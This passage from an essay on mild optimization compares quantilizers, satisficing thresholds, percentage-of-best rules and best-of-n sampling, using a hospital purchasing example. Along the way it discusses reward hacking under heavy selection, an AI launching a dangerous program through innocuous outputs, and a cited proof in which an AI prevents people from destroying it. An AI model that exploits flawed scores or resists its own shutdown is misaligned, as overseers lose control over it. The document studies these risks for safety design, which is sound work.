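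A rank cutoff requires estimating how much harm ordinary plans do instead of deciding how good a plan should be. Estimating the harm is the easier task in a hospital with years of purchasing records, but probably not when people have never attempted the kind of work being planned.

### Single steps and whole plans

The bound applies to one draw from one distribution, but most agents make many choices in a row. Taylor gave a simple example of what can go wrong if a quantilizer treats each choice separately.

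An agent plays two independent games. In each one, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The reference distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random, so we can picture each pair of choices as a point in a square with sides of length 1.

If the agent takes the top 12.5% in each game separately, both numbers are at least 0.875. These pairs fill a square in one corner with an area of 0.125 × 0.125, or 1/64. If the agent instead takes the top 12.5% of pairs, ranked by their total, it chooses from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which fill a triangle with an area of 1/8.

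Suppose all the hidden cost lies in the small square. The reference distribution lands there once in 64 draws. The agent that treats the games separately lands there every time, so its expected cost is 64 times the reference cost. The agent that ranks pairs lands there one time in eight, so its expected cost is eight times the reference cost.

| Rule | Largest risk multiplier | Average total score |
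|---|---|---|
| Top 12.5% in each game | 64 | 1.875 |
| Top 12.5% of pairs | 8 | 1.667 |
| Top 1/64 of pairs | 64 | 1.882 |

Quantilizing the games separately scores higher than ranking pairs at 12.5%, but only by applying much more selection pressure. Ranking pairs with the same multiplier of 64, as in the last row, gives a slightly higher average still, as the optimality theorem predicts. Separate quantilizing is therefore riskier than it needs to be for the score it gets.

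The gap grows quickly with the number of steps because the multipliers compound. With m steps and a cutoff of q at each, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of up to (1/q)^m. If a language model kept the top half of its options at each of 500 tokens, the limit would be 2^500, a 151-digit number that is effectively no limit. To keep the total multiplier at 100 over twelve orders, the agent would need a cutoff of about 68% at each order, so it could discard only about the worst third of its options.

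Quantilizing each step separately is acceptable if costs add up across steps. The expected cost of each step is at most 1/q times its reference cost, so the expected total is at most 1/q times the reference total. Overpaying for supplies is an example, since paying too much in March doesn't make overpaying in April any worse.

Dependence on one supplier does not fit it. Suppose the staff place 10% of orders with the cheap distributor, choosing independently each time, and these orders always score highest. The chance that the staff place twelve orders in a row there is one in a trillion, but an agent that takes the top 10% at each order always will. No single order looks unusual, and the agent makes each one only 10 times as likely as the staff would, but the hospital ends up depending entirely on one warehouse.

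Taylor gives a more extreme case, in which an AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute. The reference distribution picks each option half the time, so no single decision can be more than twice as likely as usual. Another computer records a 1 for every sale and a 0 for every purchase, and after a million entries it runs the file as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI, this launches it. If the costs of separate decisions simply added up, the risk would be at most twice the normal level. Taylor thought that quantilizing steps separately is usually safe in practice. She looked for a condition on costs that would permit ordinary cases and exclude ones like this, but left that as an open problem.

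The safer choice is therefore to rank whole plans, or whole policies if the agent has to react to events along the way. Carey does this in his experiments, where an action is a complete way of playing a game rather than a single move. But good data on whole plans is scarce. Carey builds quantilizers by training a model to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and one of his datasets contains 380 games of video pinball, so the top 1% would be fewer than four games. A hospital with ten years of quarterly plans has only 40 plans, though it may have tens of thousands of individual orders.

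### Best-of-n as a practical approximation

A language model can produce too many different responses for anyone to list and rank. Developers can still quantilize exactly, as in the hospital example, by drawing responses until one reaches the score that marks the top 1%. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) analyse this method in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* under the name "rewind-and-repeat". But the method requires an estimate of the cutoff score, which will usually differ from prompt to prompt.

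Best-of-n avoids the problem because it keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates. It is a rank rule, since only the candidates' order matters. Its risk multiplier is at most n, because it can return a particular response only if that response appears in at least one of the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the response's reference probability.

The exact distribution is almost as simple. Let F(a) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than response a, and let F⁻(a) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, then:

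probability that best-of-n returns a = F(a)^n − F⁻(a)^n

The first term is the chance that none of the draws beats a, and the second removes the cases in which a never appears. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, divide this by the reference probability P(a), which equals F(a) − F⁻(a). The result is the multiplier for response a:

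F(a)^(n−1) + F(a)^(n−2) F⁻(a) + … + F⁻(a)^(n−1)

Each of the n terms is at most 1, so the limit is again n. The formula contains only ranks, so a company that uses someone else's model can estimate the multiplier from samples, without access to the model's internal probabilities.

Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 both make a response at most 100 times as likely as before, but best-of-100 has a softer cutoff. With finely graded scores, it makes the very best response 100 times as likely and a response at the 99th percentile about 37 times as likely. About 37% of the time, none of the 100 candidates is in the top 1%, so best-of-100 returns a slightly worse response.

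Beirami and colleagues compare such methods by their KL divergence from the reference model. This is the average natural logarithm of the multiplier over the responses the method chooses, measured in nats. For a quantilizer, the divergence is log(1/q). For best-of-n, earlier papers treated it as exactly equal to log n − (n−1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes.

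| | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest risk multiplier | 100 | 100 |
| Divergence from the reference | 4.6 nats | about 3.6 nats |
| Chance of beating a random reference response on score | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Chance of choosing from the top 1% | 100% | 63% |

Which method looks better depends on how we measure the departure from ordinary behaviour. If both are allowed a divergence of 3.6 nats, the quantilizer needs a cutoff of about 2.7%, and its win rate falls to about 98.7%, below that of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues likewise find that best-of-n offers the better trade-off between win rate and divergence. If both are allowed a multiplier of 100, the quantilizer does better, as Taylor's theorem implies. The multiplier seems the right measure for protection against an unknown harm, because the harm could lie in exactly the responses whose probability rises most.

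Developers can also get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing more candidates and picking at random from the best few. If they draw 1,000 and pick one of the top ten, the multiplier is still at most 100, but the chosen candidate will be in or very near the top 1%. This takes ten times as much computation as drawing 100.

Applying best-of-n to each block of a response, rather than to the whole response, saves computation. Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and divergence with an n ten times smaller. But it is a form of step-by-step quantilizing, so Taylor's warning applies. Choosing the best of four candidates for each of ten blocks can make a whole response up to 4^10, or about a million, times as likely as it would be without selection.

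Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-n can only return something the base model could have produced, and that its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces it and on the number of draws. Suppose one response in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the score and outscores all the others. Best-of-100 returns such a response about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so about 63% of the time.

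The number of draws is therefore the same setting that worried Demski and Garrabrant, and raising it can do harm well before anything dramatic happens. Schweisthal and colleagues tested best-of-n on 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with up to 512 responses to each. As n increased, the score of the selected response kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. They propose choosing n from records of how good past responses actually were. Their more cautious rule picks the n with the largest improvement that the data support with high confidence, and uses a single draw if no improvement is certain enough. This is a sensible way to set a rank cutoff for errors common enough to measure, such as wrong answers in mathematics, but it wouldn't detect a disaster that has never occurred in the records.

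Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. They prove that, with a well-chosen n, it achieves the best possible win rate if the learned score usually orders pairs of typical responses correctly. They have the same reservation that too large an n can lead to reward hacking, so they add a penalty for responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The penalty depends on how much of a method's probability exceeds M times the reference probability. A quantilizer with q = 1/M never exceeds that limit, so their method can be seen as a relative of quantilization that allows some violations but penalizes them.

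### The bounded-output objection

One objection to quantilizers is that they are just maximizers with restricted output. A quantilizer with q = 2^−n performs roughly as well as a perfect optimizer that has to describe its chosen strategy in n bits, give or take a constant number of bits. For q = 0.01, n is about 6.6.

The first half shows that the optimizer can match the quantilizer. A fixed pseudo-random procedure can produce a long numbered list of strategies from the reference distribution. About one in 2^n of them is in the top 2^−n, so one will almost certainly appear within a few multiples of 2^n entries. The optimizer only has to specify that entry's number. For the top 1%, a list of 1,024 strategies is more than long enough, and specifying one of them takes ten bits.

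The second half shows that the quantilizer can match the optimizer. Suppose the reference distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, as if each were produced by typing a random program. Any strategy that takes n bits to describe then has a probability of at least about 2^−n, so everything in the top 2^−n of the distribution must score at least as high as the best of these strategies.

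A short message can do a lot of harm. A strategy such as "walk to a computer and type in this program" might need few bits and could start a far more dangerous system. Researchers at MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs, and were generally not satisfied with it. If quantilizing is equivalent to such a restriction, it offers no new protection.

Defenders of quantilizers can accept the first half and reject the second, which works only for a reference distribution that gives every short program a substantial probability. Nobody has a good reason to trust such a distribution. If a robot has to make coffee, almost all random motor commands will leave it twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands would need an extremely small q to make any coffee, and would then be optimizing very hard. But if people operate the robot with a joystick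 and succeed half the time, a quantilizer that samples from the top 25% of their attempts will usually make coffee and has a risk multiplier of only 4.

In the objection's terms, this second quantilizer is an imitator of a person plus an optimizer that can send it two bits. With two bits, the optimizer can choose among roughly four attempts that a person might have made. With ten bits, it can choose among about a thousand. If people at the joystick would type in a dangerous program once in a billion tries, the robot would still be very unlikely to do so with ten bits.

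The equivalence therefore seems correct but much less damaging than it first appears. It shows that q measures only how hard the agent selects, so all the safety has to come from the reference distribution. A 1% cutoff is mild when that distribution describes careful hospital buyers, but it gives no assurance when the distribution describes arbitrary programs or a model whose ordinary behaviour nobody has checked.

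## Percentage-of-best rules and combined rules

Percentage-of-best rules need no reference distribution, because they compare each action with the best one available. Moral philosophers know them as comparative satisficing, the second of the two claims that Hurka found in Slote's work. Being "reasonably close" to the best can mean two things. With U* for the highest score in the option set, they are:

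- Share of the best: U(a) ≥ s × U*, with s = 0.9, for example.
- Within n units of the best: U(a) ≥ U* − n.

Both forms measure amounts of value, so the number of higher-scoring actions doesn't matter. They fix the shortfall, which is the most the agent can give up relative to the best score, but the value level and the selection pressure vary. If the hospital's best available plan scores 80, a 90% share requires at least 72, and about 1.4% of staff plans pass. If the best plan scores 98, the requirement rises to 88.2, and only about one staff plan in 15,000 passes. An agent that samples staff plans until one passes then has a risk multiplier of about 15,000, compared with 72 when the best plan scores 80. The agent also has to know the best score, so it must search among the extreme plans that a non-maximizing agent would ideally avoid.

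Hurka rejects comparative satisficing for values such as happiness. On the comparative view, you do nothing wrong if you relieve only a reasonable percentage of someone's intense pain, even when you could relieve all of it without any sacrifice. If many people are in pain, you also do nothing wrong by leaving some of them untreated. Hurka finds both conclusions unacceptable. He thinks the view works somewhat better for achievement, since a Bach or an Einstein would still have some duty to develop his talents, but Hurka prefers maximizing there too.

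The units form is less vulnerable to the second example. With 1,000 patients in pain, a rule requiring 90% of the best result lets a doctor leave 100 untreated, while a tolerance of one patient lets the doctor leave only one untreated, however many there are. But Hurka's objection, like Bradley's objection to needless losses, applies to both forms whenever the better option requires no sacrifice and nobody has a reason to distrust its value.

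### Where to put zero

A percentage-of-best rule makes sense only if the scale has a meaningful zero. Patients treated and money saved have a natural zero, but the hospital's score doesn't. If the best plan scores 90, a 90% rule requires a score of at least 81. Adding 100 points to every score doesn't change the differences between plans, but it raises the best score to 190 and the requirement to 171, which is 71 on the old scale. Plans that originally scored between 71 and 81 therefore become acceptable.

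A percentage rule fails when the best score is negative. If the score counts only costs and the best plan scores −10, then 90% of the best is −9. No plan reaches that, so the rule rejects everything, including the best plan. A rule that accepts any plan within n units of the best still works here, but it depends on the scale. If we double every score and leave n alone, the rule becomes twice as strict. Neither negative scores nor doubling affects a rank cutoff.

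One remedy is to measure the share from a real baseline. Hurka describes comparative satisficing as requiring a percentage of the largest improvement the agent can make, which treats the current situation as zero. If the hospital's current orders score −30 and the best plan scores −10, 90% of the possible improvement is 18 points, so any plan scoring at least −12 passes. Another possible baseline is the worst achievable result. If plans range from −60 to −10, the top tenth of the range starts at −15. With either baseline, the same plans pass when someone shifts or rescales the score. Oddly, though, a terrible plan nobody would choose can lower the standard for all the others under the second version.

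### Close in score or close in rank

The similar-sounding rules "in the top 10%" and "within 10% of the best" can accept very different actions. The table uses the reference probabilities from the earlier five-plan example, with two new sets of scores.

| Plan | Reference probability | Score, crowded market | Score, one outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| B | 9% | 98 | 60 |
| C | 40% | 96 | 55 |
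| D | 30% | 93 | 50 |
| E | 20% | 70 | 40 |

A 10% rank cutoff accepts plans A and B in both markets, because the order of the plans is the same, and its risk multiplier is 10 in both. The rule "within 10% of the best" requires a score of at least 90. In the crowded market, it accepts A, B, C and D, which make up 80% of what staff would write, so an agent that draws from them in proportion to the reference distribution has a multiplier of 1.25. In the market with one outlier, the rule accepts only plan A, and the multiplier is 100.

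Armstrong suggested a quantilizer that chooses at random among actions whose score is within n% of the maximum, instead of among the top n% of actions. To compare the designs, he drew diagrams that plot each action's score against its hidden cost. In the favourable case, most actions have modest scores and low costs. Fewer actions have higher scores and still have low costs, and even fewer have the highest scores and very high costs.

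An ordinary quantilizer can miss the useful middle region if n is too large, because it accepts too many mediocre actions and achieves little, or if n is too small, because every action it accepts is harmful. Armstrong expected his closeness version to be less prone to the first problem but more prone to the second. The outlier market shows both. The rank cutoff picks plan B nine times out of ten and averages 64 points, while the closeness rule always picks plan A, which is a disaster if A scores 100 because of a flaw in the score.

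Another of Armstrong's diagrams shows a case that neither design can handle, in which high scores always come with high costs. He concludes that in that case the designers have simply chosen a terrible score.

Armstrong also suggested changing the situation so that a safe way to score well exists. The designers could reward an AI for making one paperclip, cap the reward at one, and give it simple machinery for melting and stretching steel. People could make a paperclip with this equipment, so at least one safe policy should come close to the maximum, and many similar policies probably would too. Armstrong thought his closeness rule would work best here because the designers know the maximum in advance. But if the maximum is always 1, "within 10% of the best" means an expected reward of at least 0.9, so in this case the closeness rule is equivalent to a fixed threshold.

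### Aiming for part of the achievable range

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, produced the aspiration-based designs mentioned earlier. In *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, the researchers doubt that anyone can write an objective that is safe to maximize, since people have never agreed on a full set of values and a formal version might be too complicated to verify. So they adopt the working hypothesis that an advanced AI must not maximize any function of the state of the world.

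In the simplest version, set out in *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, the agent has a single target for an expected total. It first uses its model of the world to calculate the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve, both from each state and after each action. These form a "feasibility interval". It then repeats the following steps:

1. For each action, find the value in that action's interval closest to the current target.
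2. Pick one action whose value is at or below the target and one whose value is at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the target.
4. After seeing the result, place the new target at the same relative position in the new state's interval.

SatisfIA illustrates this with an agent that shops for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which arrives before closing time two-thirds of the time. At the market it can buy three apples or six, so taking public transport yields between two and four apples on average.

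Suppose the target is three apples and the agent takes public transport. Three is halfway between two and four, so if the agent arrives, its new target is halfway between three and six, or 4.5. It then tosses a coin to choose between buying three and buying six. Its average over all trips is two-thirds of 4.5, which is three, but no single trip is certain to bring home three apples. An agent that walks and buys three apples meets the same target every time.

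The project proved that this method always meets a target within the initial interval, provided the world model predicts the results of actions correctly. It also extended the method to target intervals, because hitting an exact average may require unusually precise and therefore suspicious behaviour. In Dima and colleagues' version for several measures, the agent shifts its target region to fit what each action can achieve, and shrinks the region if necessary. If the region shrinks too quickly, the agent has fewer acceptable ways to act later.

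These designs keep expected value between a minimum and a maximum. They don't limit how far the agent moves from ordinary behaviour, so extreme gambles can still meet the target. In SatisfIA's example, an AI restores the pre-industrial temperature on average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

Dima and colleagues reject plain satisficing because an agent that needs at least a certain total is still free to maximize it. Satisficing is a special case of their approach, in which the upper end of the target interval is the highest achievable value. Even then, they note, the targets shrink along the way and later ones may end below the maximum, so the agent avoids maximizing more often than an ordinary satisficer would.

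They object to plain quantilization because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states, which soon makes ranking whole policies impossible. Ranking each step separately is feasible but loses the bound on the whole plan, as Taylor's examples showed. A random draw also gives weak protection if dangerous policies are common among the acceptable ones.

SatisfIA instead proposes using the freedom that a target leaves to favour safer actions. Possible safety criteria include how closely the agent follows a default policy learned from people, and how unpredictable it could make the world if it tried. The agent would give safer actions a higher probability without always taking the safest one, because minimizing an imperfect danger score would bring back the original problem.

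Simple criteria did not work well. In one example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. When it tries to keep its targets away from the extremes of the achievable range, it harvests six apples on each of the first two days. It does nothing for four days when it tries to avoid extreme daily harvests, and then has to rush at the end. The researchers think these criteria fail because they cover only one step, and propose others that cover more future steps but are harder to compute.

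The project began with agents that learn by trial and error. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* reports promising preliminary results for agents that aim for a set expected gain, but the team switched to planning with a known world model because of problems with the learning algorithms. It is therefore unclear how well the guarantees would hold when the model is wrong.

### From targets to soft maximization

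Heitzig's more recent papers return to a soft form of maximizing. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that tries to increase human power, measured roughly by how many different goals people could achieve. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised measure from a list of axioms. Under this measure, a person who can reliably choose between two outcomes has one bit of power, and one who can choose among four has two bits. The measure gives extra weight to the people with the least power.

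The AI chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ). Q is the long-term human power it expects after the action, in bits, and β is the degree of maximization. With β = 3, an action one bit below the best is one-eighth as likely as the best. This works like a gradual version of "within n units of the best". For a fixed β, a given difference in value always changes the odds between two actions by the same factor. But the formula has no reference distribution, so a large number of strange, high-scoring actions could together receive most of the probability.

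Heitzig and Potham say β must balance two risks. If it is too low, the AI will often take actions that reduce human power by its own measure. If it is too high, the AI will favour actions that only seem to increase human power, because the world model is wrong or the measure misses something important. As an alternative, they mention a threshold that forbids human power from ever falling below its starting level, but warn that it could be impossible to meet.

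The evidence so far consists of proofs about small, stylized situations. In one, the AI asks a person to confirm an order a suitable number of times before it acts. In another, the AI usually lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it, because that would permanently end its help. Heitzig and Potham call for independent testing of the whole approach. The approach is also hard to reconcile with SatisfIA's original hypothesis, since human power is itself a function of the state of the world.

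### Acting only with a guarantee

Taylor's second derivation of the quantilizer combines a rank cutoff with a test of value. Taylor assumed that, for actions drawn from the reference distribution, the score and the true value differ by at most k points on average, and that the agent knows nothing else about the true value. The agent can also do nothing, which is worth exactly zero, and it looks for the choice with the best worst case.

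In the worst case, the score never understates the true value, so all of the error is hidden loss. A quantilizer can multiply the average loss by at most 1/q, which gives:

guaranteed true value = average score of the top q − k/q

Taylor showed that if the agent acts at all, its best choice is a quantilizer for some q. It acts only if that quantilizer's guaranteed value is positive.

To apply this to the hospital, suppose that repeating last quarter's order counts as doing nothing and is worth exactly 50, the average score of a staff plan. Measuring every score from 50 then gives these results for the earlier normal distribution:

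| Average error k | Best cutoff q | Guaranteed gain over repeating the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 2.6% | 19.4 points |
| 0.5 points | 10.5% | 12.6 points |
| 3 points | 41% | 2.2 points |
| 4 points or more | none | none, so the agent repeats the order |

The agent keeps adding lower-ranked plans as long as they score above its current guarantee, because each such plan raises the guarantee. As the error grows, the best cutoff becomes looser, until no cutoff beats doing nothing. Both q and the minimum score change, but Taylor's rule always requires that acting beat inaction in the worst case.

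*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that satisficers and quantilizers are unlikely to be worth using, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere and significantly reduce its performance. Taylor's rule partly answers this by selecting more strictly when the score is more accurate. But the designers have to know k. If they choose the 10.5% cutoff because they believe the error is 0.5 points, but it is actually 3, the guarantee falls from a gain of 12.6 points to a loss of about 11.

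A simpler combined rule requires a plan to be in the top q and to score at least t. Both tests use the same score, so only the stricter one matters at any given moment. With a 1% cutoff and a minimum score of 80.9, for example, the minimum is the stricter test, because only 0.1% of staff plans reach it.

The agent's response to a failed test matters more. If it keeps drawing until a plan passes both tests, the risk multiplier is 1,000. If it instead draws one plan from the top 1% and does nothing when that plan scores below 80.9, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference distribution, but the agent acts only about one time in ten. This second approach keeps both a minimum score and a limit on selection pressure, but how often the agent acts varies. That trade-off is good when doing nothing is safe and loses little, which is not the case in a hospital that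 is running out of syringes.

### Discarding the top of the ranking

If the highest scores deserve the least trust, discarding them too seems natural. An agent might skip the top 0.1% of staff plans and draw from the rest of the top 1%. In the hospital example, this lowers the average score from 76.7 to 75.9 and raises the risk multiplier from 100 to 111, because the agent now draws from 0.9% of the distribution. The rule fixes the selection pressure, as an ordinary rank cutoff does, and also sets a highest acceptable rank. SatisfIA sets a similar upper limit on expected value instead of rank.

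Discarding the top-scoring plans is a mistake under the assumption behind Taylor's second derivation, that the designers know only the average error. The hidden loss could just as well be in the plans that remain. The agent would give up some score and get a worse guarantee.

The proposal needs the stronger assumption that the error grows faster than the score near the top. Plans in the top 0.1% have an average score of 83.7, about 7.8 points more than the other plans in the top 1%. Discarding them therefore raises the average true value only if their scores are inflated by at least 7.8 points more than the others' scores.

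Demski and Garrabrant give some reason to expect this. They distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law and suggest that these tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. In the first, regressional Goodhart, a high score is partly luck. In the last, adversarial Goodhart, other agents manipulate the measure, which is especially hard to observe while optimization is weak. Tests on ordinary plans might therefore miss the worst errors.

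But luck alone doesn't justify discarding the top-scoring plans. Suppose that true value and random error both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations of 8 and 6, which gives the hospital's scores their standard deviation of 10. A plan that scores 80.9 then has an expected true value of 69.8. Although the score overstates the plan's expected value, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, so the top plans remain the best choice on average.

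The answer can change if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from an excellent plan, so expected true value can rise with the score up to some point and then fall. If the designers knew the distributions of both the errors and the true values, they could calculate the peak and have the agent take a plan at that score, with no random draw. However, small mistakes about these distributions, particularly the distribution of true values, can move the peak a long way.

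## What happens when more options become available

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent has only four plans, a, b, c and d, with scores of 80, 75, 60 and 50. Four rules would each accept just a and b: a fixed threshold of 73.3, the equivalent cutoff at the top 1% of staff plans, a minimum of 90% of the best score (here 72), and a cutoff at the top 50% of the available options.

Quantilizers and the 50% rule could both be described as accepting "the top x%" of plans, but they respond very differently to new options. A quantilizer ranks a plan against a reference distribution, which stays the same when someone adds a plan to the option set. The 50% rule, unlike the rank cutoffs discussed so far, ranks each plan among the available options, so adding a plan can change the ranks of the others.

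| Change to the option set | Threshold of 73.3, or top 1% of staff plans | At least 90% of the best | Top 50% of the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a, b | a, b | a, b |
| Add a better plan, e, which scores 95 | e, a, b | e | e, a |
| Add two useless plans, which score 40 and 30 | a, b | a, b | a, b, c |
| Add two near-copies of a, which also score 80 | a, both copies, b | a, both copies, b | a, both copies |
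| Remove c and d | a, b | a, b | a |

Under the 50% rule, b is acceptable among four plans but not when a and b are the only ones. The mediocre plan c becomes acceptable because someone added two plans that nobody would choose. A supplier who wanted the hospital to accept c could submit some terrible offers alongside it.

### When a better option arrives

Adding a better option changes the verdict on old plans under the 90% rule but not under the fixed threshold. Which result is right depends partly on whether it is ever reasonable to turn down something better, which is an old dispute. In *How to Think About Satisficing*, Tucker considers a choice between a life with 9 million units of well-being and one with 9 million and one. Critics of satisficing say the extra unit is a reason to choose the second life, and that only a competing consideration, such as someone's rights, could justify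 refusing it.

Tucker accepts that the extra unit is a reason, but he distinguishes between a reason justifying a choice and requiring it. On the view he sets out, you have to take a better option only if the alternative isn't good enough. Otherwise, taking the better option is reasonable but optional. A fixed threshold works the same way, since plan e joins a and b on the list without removing either. Tucker claims only that the critics have failed to refute this view, and he leaves a positive argument for it to another time.

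He also discusses cases with no best option. In one, a genie offers you any level of well-being you name, so you could always have named a higher one. Some philosophers conclude that any choice would be irrational, but many think you could reasonably pick some very high level. A rule that requires 90% of the best value fails here because there is no best value, but a fixed threshold and a rank in a fixed reference distribution both still work. An AI that can always improve its plan a little by searching longer is in a similar position, at least until it has to act, for example because the hospital needs its syringes.

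### Sen's two conditions

The economist Amartya Sen used two conditions to test whether choices from different sets fit together:

- Contraction, or alpha: if an option is acceptable in a set, it is also acceptable in every smaller set that contains it.
- Expansion, or beta: if two options are both acceptable in a set and the set grows, either both remain acceptable or neither does.

Sen used sporting champions to explain two consistency conditions on choice. If the world champion is from Pakistan, she must also be the champion of Pakistan. If Pakistan has two joint champions and one of them is a world champion, the other must be too.

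| Rule | Contraction | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value threshold | Meets | Meets |
| Rank in a fixed reference distribution | Meets | Meets |
| Percentage of the best | Meets | Fails |
| Rank within the option set | Fails | Fails |

A fixed threshold meets both conditions because whether a plan passes never depends on the other plans. The same is true of a rank in a fixed reference distribution. Under a percentage-of-best rule, removing options can only lower the best score or leave it unchanged, so the requirement never rises and any accepted plan that remains is still accepted. But the rule fails the expansion condition. If two plans score 90 and 85, both pass a 90% rule. When a plan that scores 98 is added, the requirement rises to 88.2, so the first plan still passes and the second doesn't.

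The table of plans above shows both failures of the 50% rule. Removing c and d makes b unacceptable, which violates contraction. Adding e makes b unacceptable but leaves a acceptable, which violates expansion.

*Extending rational choice behavior* (2017) gives the standard result that, under fairly weak assumptions, a rule meets both conditions exactly when it always picks the top options of a single transitive preference. For Bradley's version of the threshold rule, that preference ranks options by the capped value min(U(a), t).

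A percentage-of-best rule also corresponds to a preference, but not a transitive one. If three plans score 100, 92 and 84, the second is within 10% of the first and the third is within 10% of the second, but the third is not within 10% of the first. The psychologist Duncan Luce described a similar pattern in 1956. People cannot taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but they can taste the spoonful that enough extra grains add up to.

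A quantilizer can lose its consistency if the designers adjust the reference distribution to fit the available options. Suppose a supplier closes, and the designers remove its plans from the distribution and scale up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. If the removed plans mostly had low scores, every remaining plan now ranks worse, and some that passed before will fail. The rule has become a weighted ranking within the option set. Leaving the distribution unchanged avoids this, but then the top 1% may contain no available plans.

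### When the alternatives carry information

Sen doubted that breaking these conditions is always irrational. In one of his examples, a polite guest never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered a medium slice and a small one, she takes the small one. If the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. Her choices violate contraction, because the medium slice becomes acceptable only when the large one is added, yet she doesn't seem irrational.

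One reply is that the example describes the options incompletely. The guest cares about the size of her slice and whether it is the largest on the plate. To her, a medium slice when a larger one is available is a different option from a medium slice when it is the largest, so she never reverses a preference. The reply is convincing here, but it becomes empty if we use it too freely. If every option's description listed all the alternatives, choices from different sets could never be inconsistent.

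New options can also provide information. If a new supplier offers syringes at half the usual price, the hospital may have been overpaying. In that case, the designers can lower the estimated value of plan a, which uses the old supplier, and keep the threshold where it was. This seems better than letting the number of options change the standard, because a real fall in prices would lower plan a's score but fake offers would not.

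I would not treat all violations as equally bad, and the difference between the two conditions matters here.

 

It often makes sense for an acceptable option to become unacceptable when better ones are added. When a treatment that cures 90% of patients arrives, one that cures 50% may no longer be good enough, even though it was the best available last year. A rule is much harder to defend if adding useless treatments makes a bad treatment acceptable.

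### What counts as one option

Any rule that counts options needs a way to tell one option from another, which Tucker calls "controversial business". He roughly defines options as states of affairs the agent can bring about in its circumstances, and adds that searching for more options can itself be an option. Someone with an offer on her house can accept it or wait for others, and waiting might be her best option, her worst or something in between. Searching for another hour likewise has an expected score for the purchasing agent. Once the agent has a plan that reaches the threshold, the threshold gives it no reason to keep searching, but allows it to do so if the expected score of searching also reaches the threshold.

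Other philosophers disagree about whether an option has to be something the agent would carry through. In a 1986 case, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe a professor who is invited to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review on time, but if he accepts, he will never write it. Under a percentage-of-best rule, declining may fall short if "accept and write" counts as an option, because that option sets the standard. Otherwise, declining may be the best he can do. Under a fixed threshold, declining has the same status either way.

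Plans are hardest to count when some are near-copies of each other. Suppose the delivery for plan d could arrive at any of 1,000 minutes, and the plan's score varies very slightly with the arrival time. The hospital now has 1,003 plans instead of four. A rule that accepts the top 50% accepts a, b, c and 498 versions of d, the worst of the original four. If plan a has the 1,000 versions instead, about half of them pass and b fails.

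Dividing a plan's weight among its versions solves this problem. If each of the original four plans has a weight of 25%, each version of d gets 0.025%. Plans a and b still make up the top 50%, so splitting d has no effect. A reference distribution built from people's behaviour divides the weight automatically. If staff write plan a once in every hundred plans, its versions have a total probability of 1%, however many there are. The quantilizer's bound also applies to the versions as a group, so their total probability can rise by a factor of at most 1/q.

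Designers who set the weights by hand have to decide which plans count as versions of the same plan. Grouping by supplier gives different weights from grouping by delivery schedule, and neither grouping is obviously correct. Designers can avoid this choice by basing the weights on observed behaviour, but only for the kinds of plans that people have written.

Splitting a plan into several versions never changes whether it passes a fixed threshold, but it can change which plan the agent picks. If a has 1,000 versions and b has one, an agent that picks uniformly among passing plans picks a version of a 99.9% of the time instead of half the time. This would be dangerous if the agent wrote its own list of candidates, because it could fill the list with trivial variations on a harmful plan. Drawing in proportion to a fixed reference distribution prevents this too.

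### Searching more widely

An agent also gains options when it looks at more existing plans. In the hospital example, 0.1% of staff plans score at least 80.9. If the agent samples n plans, the chance that at least one reaches that threshold is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 10% for 100 samples, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000.

The extra samples make a passing plan easier to find without changing which plans pass. The top 1% of staff plans also still begins at 73.3. But "the best plan found" and "90% of the best plan found" both become stricter standards as n increases.

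The same is true of selection pressure. Suppose the agent takes the first sampled plan that passes and does nothing if none of its n samples passes. With an acceptance rate of r, the probability that it submits a particular acceptable plan is:

Q(a) = P(a) × (1 − (1 − r)^n) / r

The numerator is the chance of finding at least one acceptable plan in n samples. It approaches 1 as n grows, so the multiplier levels off at 1/r. For best-of-n, the upper bound on the multiplier is n, which keeps growing.

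| Samples | Chance that a plan reaches 80.9 | Typical (median) best score | Multiplier, threshold of 80.9 | Multiplier, top 1% | Limit on multiplier, best plan found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 74.6 | 95 | 63 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 82.0 | 632 | 100 | 1,000 |
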